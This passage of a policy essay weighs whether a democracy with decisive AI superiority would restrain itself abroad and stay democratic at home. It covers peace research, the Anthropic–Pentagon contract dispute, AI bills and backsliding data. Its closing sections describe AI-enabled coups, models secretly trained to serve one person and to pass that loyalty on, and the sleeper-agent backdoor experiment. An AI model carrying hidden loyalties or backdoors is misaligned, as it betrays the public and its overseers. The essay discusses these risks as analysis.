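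*Reassessing the Democratic Peace* (Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell, 2018) compares V-Dem's scores for elections, the legislature, the courts, press freedom and civil society (organizations such as unions, charities and campaign groups) with the start of military disputes that killed at least one person. It uses more than half a million observations, each covering a pair of countries in one year from 1900 to 2010. Taken alone, each feature was associated with fewer deadly disputes when both countries scored highly. With all five in one model, elections no longer had a detectable effect and press freedom lost most of its effect. Legislatures and courts still seemed to have an effect, and civil society had the largest.

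The five scores rise and fall together, so their effects are hard to separate, and competitive elections may be what keeps courts and civil society strong. The published version of the research, *Civil Society and the Democratic Peace* (Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell, 2020), also found that elections and civil society have a greater effect together. Term limits provide other evidence that elections matter, because a leader who cannot run again has less reason to avoid an unpopular war. In data on 177 countries between 1816 and 2001, democracies whose leaders could not run again were as prone to conflict as autocracies. In countries that allowed two terms, conflict was less likely in a leader's first term than in the second.

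Evidence that democracies are more peaceful towards everyone is much weaker. *Assessing the Dyadic Nature of the Democratic Peace, 1918–88* (Rousseau, Gelpi and colleagues, 1996) studied individual states instead of pairs and accounted for whether each state was satisfied with the status quo. It found signs that democracies get into fewer crises with any kind of country, but once a crisis had begun, they held back from violence mainly when the opponent was also a democracy. *Evaluating the Monadic Democratic Peace* (Quackenbush and Rudy, 2009) found little, if any, support for the idea that democracies are generally more peaceful, using four measures of democracy to examine how often countries had conflicts and how likely they were to start them.

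Deaths in battle suggest that democratic governments try hardest to save their own soldiers. Estimates from wars between 1816 and 1997, adjusted for differences in power, imply that a democracy lost about 6,000 soldiers in an average war and killed about 52,000, while other states lost about 22,000 and killed about 11,000. The difference in enemy deaths was statistically significant, but the difference in their own losses narrowly missed the usual threshold. Better weapons and tactics may explain much of the pattern, and a democracy that dominated others through AI would also have better weapons.

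Whether the democratic peace would survive such dominance depends on what causes that peace. *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 1999) argues that democratic leaders are more likely than autocrats to lose office if they lose a war. They therefore put more resources into winning and start only wars they expect to win. Democracies avoid fighting each other because each would face an opponent that would fight hard. If this explanation is right, weak countries, even democratic ones, would have little protection from a country with decisive AI superiority, because it could expect to win almost any war.

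A different explanation is that voters think it is wrong to attack a democracy. Survey experiments quoted in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest that people are reluctant to attack other democracies mainly because they find them less threatening and have moral objections, not because they expect a costly war or a defeat. This restraint could last even if one side became far stronger. But it would not protect people who live under dictators, who have the least control over whatever their governments do to provoke a war.

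Voters also restrain their leaders because, as Immanuel Kant argued in 1795, citizens hesitate to bring the miseries of war upon themselves. But a government can spare most citizens those miseries. Caverley's *Democratic Militarism* argues that the average voter becomes more willing to use force when expensive equipment replaces soldiers and richer taxpayers pay for it. In one of the book's examples, the war in Algeria, France increased its troops two and a half times between 1955 and 1957 but its spending nearly eight times. It exempted much of the middle class from service and kept most conscripts away from the fighting. In a September 1957 poll, 51% of French respondents named the war as the country's most important problem, but only 9% named it as the most important for themselves and their families. An army of AI-controlled drones could spare citizens even more completely.

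War can also damage the restraints themselves. *War and Democratic Backsliding* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2026) reports that some governments use wars to censor the media, purge judges and suspend constitutions. The damage occurs in a country's first conflicts, in civil wars, in highly divided societies and in wars the government wins. A dominant power would expect to win its wars, which is worrying, but a country like the United States has already fought many, so a new war would not be a first conflict.

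### Sen's claim and the Bengal famine

The economist Amartya Sen argued that famines do not occur in functioning democracies. Rulers never starve in a famine, so they need some other reason to prevent one. Newspapers warn a democratic government early that people are going hungry, and voters punish it if it does nothing. Prevention is usually affordable because a famine tends to threaten only a small part of the population, and a government can offer those people paid work so they can buy food. India has avoided famine on the scale of the 1943 Bengal famine since independence in 1947, despite severe droughts. China, which had no competitive elections or free press, lost tens of millions of people in the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward of 1958.

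Two to three million people died in the famine of 1943 in Bengal, then a province of British India. Japan had conquered Burma, which used to supply rice, and a cyclone had damaged the harvest. Military spending pushed up prices until many laborers could no longer afford food. Amartya Sen calculated that Bengal had more food in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine, although other researchers think the shortage was worse than his figures imply. British officials made matters worse by removing boats and rice from coastal areas to keep them from a Japanese invasion force. The government in London refused or only partly met several requests for grain shipments.

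During the Bengal famine of 1943, Britain had a working parliament, rival parties and newspapers that could criticize ministers. It had postponed its general election because of the war, but an election would not have helped, since people in Bengal could not vote in it. A minority of them could vote for a provincial assembly, but the British governor could overrule it, and London controlled shipping and military policy. The war also threatened Britain's own food supply, and there the government rationed food so that nobody starved.

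Sen saw no contradiction between the Bengal famine of 1943 and his claim that famines do not occur in functioning democracies, because colonial India was not a democracy. The famine supports the claim that democracies protect people who can vote, but refutes the claim that democratic governments do not let people under their power starve. The argument for democratic dominance needs something like the second claim, because foreigners under AI dominance would be in much the same position as Bengalis in 1943.

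An autocratic empire would not necessarily have treated Bengal better. In northern Vietnam, a famine under Japanese occupation killed between several hundred thousand and two million people in 1944 and 1945. The British-owned press did eventually help in Bengal. *The Statesman*, a Calcutta newspaper, printed photographs of the starving in August 1943 and fierce editorials in October. Sen, who saw the famine as a child, believed that this coverage forced Parliament to pay attention and the government to expand relief, though a great many people had already died by then.

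### Citizens who act for strangers

Reporting in *The Statesman* could help because some people in Britain cared what happened in Bengal. The best reason to expect democracies to restrain themselves abroad is that people who care about foreigners have sometimes won against powerful interests in their own country. The British campaign against slavery is probably the most impressive case, because the people it helped were thousands of miles away and most of the campaigners had nothing material to gain.

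A court made the first important breakthrough against British slavery. James Somerset, an enslaved man whose owner had brought him to London, escaped in 1771. The owner had him captured and put on a ship bound for Jamaica. Somerset's English godparents asked a court to free him, and in 1772 the judge, Lord Mansfield, ruled that the owner could not force him to leave the country. Somerset could use an English court because he was in England, but the ruling did not free anyone in Jamaica.

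To end the slave trade, campaigners had to persuade Parliament. A small committee began organizing in London in 1787. By 1792 it had helped gather more than 500 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, though only a few percent of the population could vote. Hundreds of thousands of people were also refusing to buy sugar from slave plantations. The House of Commons voted that year to abolish the slave trade gradually, but the House of Lords delayed. After war with revolutionary France began in 1793, the government restricted public meetings, and reformers of every kind came under suspicion. The campaign collapsed for about a decade.

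The British Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Before the second vote, enslaved people had rebelled in Jamaica, Parliament had reformed the electoral system, and more than a million people had signed new petitions. The law freed about 800,000 people, but it paid £20 million to their owners and nothing to them, and made most of them keep working for their former owners until 1838. The slave trade was profitable when Parliament banned it, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, though some historians think falling profits made abolition easier.

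The campaign succeeded in a country that was far from a full democracy. It relied mainly on petitions, pamphlets, meetings and boycotts, which fits the finding of Hegre and colleagues that civil society matters more for peace than elections do. Today's democracies and autocracies also differ in whether they allow such campaigns. An American can start a national movement against what the government does abroad, while a Chinese citizen who tried would risk prison.

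But this protection belongs to the citizens, who decide when to use it. The law against slavery came 46 years after the first abolition committee, and the campaign was weakest during a war, when the government could present dissent as disloyalty. Enslaved people in Jamaica could rebel, and many died doing so. When the petitions stopped in the 1790s, the enslaved had no lawful way to restart them.

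## Do voters control a democracy's AI advantage?

If people abroad must rely on a democracy's citizens to act for them, those citizens need some control over what their country does with AI. In the United States, voters exercise that control indirectly. They elect Congress, which makes the laws and approves the money, and the president, who directs the agencies that buy AI. The agencies sign contracts with companies, which train the models and set rules for their use. If any of these steps fails, someone other than the voters is in control.

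### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Its terms barred the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Around September 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026), the Pentagon began pressing the company to drop these restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." In January 2026, according to court records cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into the Pentagon's AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept it.

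Amodei refused on February 26. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave a different reason for each exception. He objected to surveillance of Americans because the government can already buy detailed records of their movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models are too unreliable, and he granted that such weapons might one day be critical for defense. Neither exception covered surveillance of foreigners, and nor did the limits in his essays.

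Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, DW reported. But he also said the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). The two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who would decide. Anthropic told Fortune that the last compromise text came with legal language that would have let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will" (*Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex*, 2026).

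On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk," a label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The formal designation followed on March 3. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from subcontracting to it.

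Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked one designation. According to MeriTalk, she found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing them, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. Their conduct didn't fit a real fear of sabotage, because days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its technology, and the government was still discussing work with the company on its Mythos model. Lin also ruled against eight other agencies that had ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

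On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on a broader 2018 procurement law, which covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law does not require bad motives, because its definition concerns a company's conduct, not its reasons. Anthropic had objected that there was no remote switch to turn Claude off. The court answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

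Judge Karen Henderson dissented, noting that the statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage." She concluded that the statute covers deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. A Republican president had appointed Henderson too, so the judges did not split along party lines.

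Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition summarized in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By June, the Pentagon had already finished about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google.

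### A company's veto or a government's revenge?

Supporters of the Pentagon see a company trying to veto the decisions of an elected government. Americans can vote out a president who misuses AI, but not Amodei. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of essential technology controlling its lawful military uses. A company with different politics could use such control to stop the military from defending an ally. Pentagon officials also feared that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. They cited an executive's questions about how a contractor had used Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently the January capture of Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding,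 and Amodei says the company has never objected to particular operations.

Anthropic's supporters think the government punished the company for limiting the government's power. The Pentagon could have bought from someone else if it disliked the terms, as it soon did, but the designation went much further. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and other suppliers could see what they might lose by refusing.

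These accounts are compatible, because one is about Anthropic's refusal and the other is about the government's response. An elected government may insist on buying AI without a private company's restrictions, but that does not entitle it to punish a company that refuses to sell on those terms. The OpenAI deal weakens both accounts. Because a competitor was ready to supply the military, Anthropic's refusal could hardly be a veto and was a poor safeguard against surveillance.

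Congress should have settled the question. Parnell said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, while Amodei said buying and combining their records was legal. Congress could have passed a law specifying which purchases were allowed and which needed a warrant. Without one, a cabinet secretary and a chief executive argued in a contract negotiation over the privacy of more than 300 million people. Hegseth at least answered to an elected president, but voters had never had a clear choice on the matter.

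The courts restrained the government, but unevenly. Lin temporarily blocked the California designation within weeks. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, partly because the country was in "an active military conflict." Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. She and Katsas treated this as a reason to defer to the Pentagon. Lin concluded the opposite, because every other company's model is a black box too. If Rao's view prevails, judges will have less power over military AI the harder it is to understand.

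### Promises and bills

American AI companies' safety obligations to the public still depend heavily on promises. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The commitments are voluntary. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, they include internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and the White House was considering making them binding.

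The companies have until December 31 to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that board reviews are also set for January. Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

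Companies also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, so hiring one's own auditor is not absurd. But after the Enron fraud, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect those auditors and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. A voluntary accord has no comparable inspections or criminal penalties. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups in a letter asking the Senate for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. The groups wrote that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow.

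Congress has been slow to pass AI laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. By December there were three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

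Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and contains no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version from July had a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would leave testing to independent organizations.

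The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of the act would not take effect for 18 months.

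Anthropic has circulated its own bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the leaked draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. Companies may propose laws like anyone else, but a company that wants democratic oversight in principle may still prefer that its own oversight be mild.

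### Who controls the companies?

Whoever controls the company makes the decisions that the law doesn't cover. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, an October article in Fortune, describes who would control the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, 50.1% of the vote belongs to a single share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own. The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

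This structure could help Anthropic turn down profitable but dangerous work, because outside investors could not force the company to take it. But it gives the public no say in Anthropic's policies, and even someone who bought shares to change those policies would have almost no influence.

A nonprofit foundation formally controls OpenAI. Since a restructuring in October 2025, it has had the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation got about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The nonprofit also had formal control in November 2023, but when its board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, nearly all the employees threatened to leave and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

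Voters have had more influence over OpenAI's structure than over Anthropic's. Because OpenAI began as a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are both elected, could object to its restructuring. They used this power to obtain commitments, including one that a safety committee of the nonprofit could halt the release of a model. But only those two states' voters elect these officials, whose power over OpenAI depended on how it happened to be founded.

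### What the public wants

American public opinion and national policy differ sharply on how fast AI should develop. In an AP-NORC survey (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said it was developing too slowly. Hashim and colleagues mention another poll in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown. Trump, however, has promised to expand data centers rapidly despite local concerns.

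These polls don't show that Americans would accept a smaller lead over China. Someone can want AI to develop more slowly and still want the United States to stay ahead, and people answering a question about speed alone don't have to choose between the two. A large majority in a poll also doesn't have much effect on elections if few people base their vote on the issue.

Voters had a more direct say on November 3, 2026, when communities in ten states voted on 41 measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count, as reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). Opponents mostly talked about electricity bills and water and air pollution, so the votes were not really about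 superintelligence. They could still affect it, because computing power is the largest part of the American advantage. Companies rejected by one town can build elsewhere only as long as enough other towns are willing.

### "No one voted for this"

Some critics think these arguments are about details, and that nobody asked the public the main question. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that a democratic process would have to start with whether to build AGI at all. "No one voted for this," he writes, and he thinks no public would. Companies ask people only how they would adjust the technology. For example, Anthropic once invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude, but the company decided what to do with their answers. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, similarly accuses AI companies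 of deploying extremely dangerous technology without people's consent.

One reply is that elected governments chose to permit the AI race. Americans elected the president who promised to win it and the Congress that has not stopped it. Democracies rarely vote on inventions, and they held no vote on cars or the internet. If every new technology needed a majority's approval in advance, people would lose much of their freedom to try things that their neighbors dislike.

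This reply works well for ordinary technologies, but Amodei himself says powerful AI might be the most serious national security threat in a century. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to letting governments have a say. The history of nuclear weapons doesn't fully support either side. Nobody voted for the Manhattan Project, and Congress funded it while most members had no idea what it was. But in 1946, a year after Hiroshima, Congress put nuclear materials and the plants that made them under a civilian commission, which shows that representatives can take control of a technology they never approved if they act in time.

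The critics are right that American voters never made a considered choice to seek superintelligence. Tacit permission is weak evidence of consent when, as ARI complains in its letter, neither the public nor lawmakers have much insight into what the newest models can do. Lovely also claims that every public would refuse, but that is a guess. Wanting AI to slow down is very different from wanting to ban it, and elected representatives have the power to slow it or ban it.

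Amodei told CBS in September that he could accept "some kind of joint governance" by a combination of elected governments, though he called it "the work of years." He distrusts control by a single government because he thinks it could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. But on his own timetable, companies might build powerful AI before anyone agrees on how to govern it.

### What democratic control would take

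To put the American AI advantage under democratic control, Congress would have to decide the questions that Hegseth and Amodei fought over. It could require a warrant before the government combines purchased records about Americans, and it could specify when a weapon may fire without a human decision. The three frontier AI bills would mainly regulate what companies build and release, so passing one would not settle what the government may do with a finished model.

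Voters and legislators would also need to know what the companies have built, including models they have not released. That requires inspectors whose access doesn't depend on the companies' permission, and public reports detailed enough for Congress to act on. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, but even if Congress passed it at once, an 18-month delay means most of it would not take effect until mid-2028. Democrats will control Congress from January, which may help the bills, though Trump could veto them.

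Any law strong enough to control the companies would also give the president more power over them. The president can fire the head of the Commerce Department, and an administration that called a supplier a security risk over a contract term could also threaten to block its next model. The law would need to limit the grounds for blocking a model, make the regulator publish its reasons, and let a court review them within days or weeks. Without these limits, voters might lose some control over the president even if the law gave them control over the companies.

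The Chinese government has more control over its AI companies. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for public chatbots that could influence opinion, and a 2017 law obliges organizations to assist state intelligence work. A Chinese company punished for refusing the army's terms could not expect a judge to call the punishment baseless. But Chinese citizens cannot vote out their leaders, so the party's power over DeepSeek or Alibaba gives citizens no control over AI.

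## Could a democracy with decisive AI superiority stop being one?

Legal limits on a government's use of AI protect people only as long as the government obeys the law and voters can replace it. Countries sometimes lose these protections, and a decisive advantage in AI could outlast the democracy that gained it. The case for democratic dominance therefore depends on whether the dominant power would stay democratic.

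### The latest ratings

The United States has the strongest AI but no longer rates among the strongest democracies. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) gives it 0.57 for 2025 on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which combines free elections with civil liberties and checks on the government. It ranked 51st of 179 countries and lost its classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years, though it is still classified as an electoral democracy. Other democracies that matter for AI scored higher: France 0.80, the Netherlands 0.77, South Korea 0.74, Japan 0.73, Taiwan 0.70 and the United Kingdom 0.69, while China scored 0.04.

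The American score had been 0.75 a year earlier. V-Dem gives a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the new score, so the fall is too large to be noise. Of more than 25,000 yearly scores since 1789, only 36 show a larger drop from the previous year. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded. In the United States, Congress's restraint of the president declined most, from 0.86 to 0.61, while the courts' restraint declined only from 0.90 to 0.84.

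*Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), by the American nonprofit Freedom House, gives the United States 81 points out of 100 and China 9. Up to 40 points are for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. The US score is the country's lowest since Freedom House began publishing such scores in 2002, though Freedom House still rates the country "Free."

A July 2026 survey of 568 political scientists was slightly more encouraging. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that they rated American democracy 60 out of 100 on average, up from a low of 53 in April 2025 but below the 67 of November 2024. Experts recently rated the United Kingdom 83 and Canada 88. Asked to describe the American system, 55% chose free and fair elections with only moderate checks on power, and 41% chose tilted elections with weak checks.

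All three ratings rely on expert judgment. V-Dem's statistical model can correct for one harsh grader, but not for a mistake that all the experts share. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng pointed out in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy. Bright Line Watch adjusts some of its experts' forecasts because they have been too pessimistic in the past. In a commentary printed in the *Democracy Report* itself, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators say the report uses "inflated language" and overstates the global decline. But they stand by the data and call the American fall "the big story" of the year.

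Some of the evidence about the United States doesn't depend on expert opinion. In 2025 President Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor. He also dismissed the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies. Trump's supporters can reply that an elected president should control the executive branch, and that voters chose him to do so. This is a reasonable view of who should run an agency, but it leaves open who would stop a president who broke the law.

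American elections seem to be in better condition than the checks on government between elections. V-Dem's scores for 2025 still relied on the 2024 election, so the midterms of November 2026 were the next real test. Before the vote, CIVICUS's *USA* (2026) warned of aggressive gerrymandering, federal collection of voter data and threats against election workers. The president's party still lost Congress. Van Green's *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (2026) reports that nearly all voters who backed Democrats, and 81% of those who backed Republicans, were confident that their own vote had been counted accurately. Accurate counting doesn't make district boundaries fair, but a government that can lose an election is far from being an autocracy.

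### How elected leaders dismantle democracies

During the Cold War, democracies that failed usually fell to military coups. Coups have recently happened in Mali, Niger and Myanmar, but in richer countries the greater danger now comes from elected leaders who gradually remove the limits on their own power. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls this "executive aggrandizement."

Hungary is the standard example. Viktor Orbán's party won 53% of the vote in 2010, which gave it two-thirds of the seats and the power to rewrite the constitution. It forced out hundreds of judges by lowering their retirement age and redrew the electoral districts, while Orbán's allies bought up much of the press. Each step was legal or nearly so, and none required military force. V-Dem's score for Hungary in 2025 was 0.32.

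According to Nord and colleagues, American democracy declined as much in about a year as Hungary's did in over four years, Serbia's in eight, and India's and Turkey's in about a decade. But they also report that countries have turned around about 70% of such declines in recent decades, usually near the end of the leader's first term. Poland began to recover when its governing party lost the 2023 election, although its democracy score is still below its 2015 level.

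### What a small yearly risk adds up to

Rich democracies have rarely failed. Adam Przeworski and his colleagues counted 32 democracies that, between 1951 and 1990, had a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. These democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level without a breakdown. The risk may not have been zero, since even with a true risk of 0.4% a year, there would be no breakdowns over that many years about one time in 20. More recently, though, Hungary's democracy began to decline when the country's income was well above Argentina's 1975 level.

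Freedom House's figures give a higher estimate. It says that 76 of the 87 countries it rated Free in 2005 have remained Free ever since, a loss of about 0.7% a year. This probably overstates the risk for rich countries, because the 87 include many poorer ones and a country can lose its Free rating without becoming an autocracy.

If the risk of breakdown is h every year, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)^T, and the chance of at least one breakdown is 1 − (1 − h)^T.

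| Yearly risk | Over 20 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 8% | 18% | 33% |
| 0.7% | 13% | 30% | 50% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% |

These figures would be worrying but tolerable if countries could recover, as they usually can today. Suppose a country that loses its democracy has a 5% chance of regaining it each year. With a 1% yearly risk of breakdown, the chance that the country is an autocracy after 50 years is then about 16%, compared with 39% if recovery were impossible. This chance never rises above one in six, which is h/(h + r), where h is the yearly risk of breakdown and r is the yearly chance of recovery.

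Lock-in would reduce r, the rate at which failed democracies recover, to zero. If a ruler's AI could prevent every coup, uprising and lost election, one failure would be permanent, and the chance that a democracy had failed would keep rising towards certainty. Defenders of democratic dominance expect an autocracy's AI to have this effect, and they have no reason to think a former democracy's AI would work differently.

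Assuming a constant risk may overstate or understate the danger. Old, rich democracies are probably safer than the average, and the longer one survives, the more likely it is to be sturdy. But the historical rates come from a world in which leaders needed many people to carry out their orders, and the risk might be much higher during a rapid transition to powerful AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could soon drive a century of technological progress in under ten years. At that speed, a four-year presidential term would contain about 40 years of change, while courts and legislatures would still work at a human pace. A country that got through those years with good safeguards might then face a very low risk, so the early years of AI superiority may matter more than the following fifty.

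### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

Late on December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. A commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out. Most of the soldiers held back, and the lawmakers voted to end martial law within hours. Yoon eventually lost office. South Korea remained a democracy partly because some soldiers were reluctant to follow orders.

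Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research nonprofit Forethought, that AI could remove this protection. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the people most likely to use AI to stage a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. They focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and describe three ways it could make a coup easier.

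One danger is that AI could replace the soldiers and civil servants whose cooperation every ruler needs, shrinking what selectorate theory calls the leader's winning coalition to a few people. The leader would not have to hide anything, because the machines could be openly designed to obey the chain of command, with the president or a general at the top. Such a force would have emptied the South Korean parliament after the president declared martial law in December 2024.

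The loyalty could also be secret. A company's chief executive, or a spy on its staff, could train a model to serve one person while it appeared to serve everyone. If that model helped to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and after a few years the army, the police and the tax office might all depend on AI that secretly served the same person. Experiments suggest that this is technically possible. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. In a later test, four teams searched a model for a hidden objective that Anthropic had trained into it. Three found it, but the team that could not examine the model's internal workings or its training data failed.

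A small group could also gain power through exclusive access to the best AI. Its members could plan with the equivalent of millions of brilliant strategists and hackers, while their opponents had only older, publicly available models. Companies already withhold some models from the public, though so far only for months.

A violent AI coup would need large numbers of military robots, or human forces that depended on AI, and no country has gone that far. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), Davidson describes another route that would need less equipment, in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances. This is Orbán's method with fewer people in a position to object. Nord and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 300,000 federal employees left the US government in 2025. Today a president who drives out officials has to find loyal and competent replacements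 or accept that less work gets done, but good enough AI could do the work instead.

### Winning abroad and losing at home

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to superintelligence also implies a threat to American democracy. People who want the United States to reach superintelligence first usually assume that it would overpower any foreign army. If so, whoever controlled it could also overpower everyone else in the United States, and democracy would survive only with their goodwill. The controller might be a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment. The paper argues that a race makes this worse because it forces the project to be fast and secret, which leaves the public no time to decide how to control it. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one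 dominated by China or Russia, but they doubt that the United States would still be democratic after it won.

Nuclear weapons show that power abroad doesn't always become power at home. An American president can destroy any foreign capital but can't use a warhead to arrest a senator or win an election. AI is much more useful for domestic repression, since the same systems that find enemies abroad, read their messages and guide drones to them would also work on Americans. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore strong if the AI advantage is decisive, but much weaker if it is a lead of a few months, which would not let anyone overpower the US Army.

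Supporters of a democratic lead share some of this worry. Amodei warns that autonomous weapons could leave too few "fingers on the button," and he worries about a "rogue corporate actor" as well as a dictator. But if Katzke and Futerman are right, superiority over other countries would make the domestic legal limits he relies on hard to enforce.

### Does empire come home?

The philosopher Hannah Arendt described an older version of this fear in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). She argued that European empires had a "boomerang effect." Officials overseas got used to ruling by decree over people they considered inferior, and these habits and ideas later helped make totalitarian rule possible in Europe.

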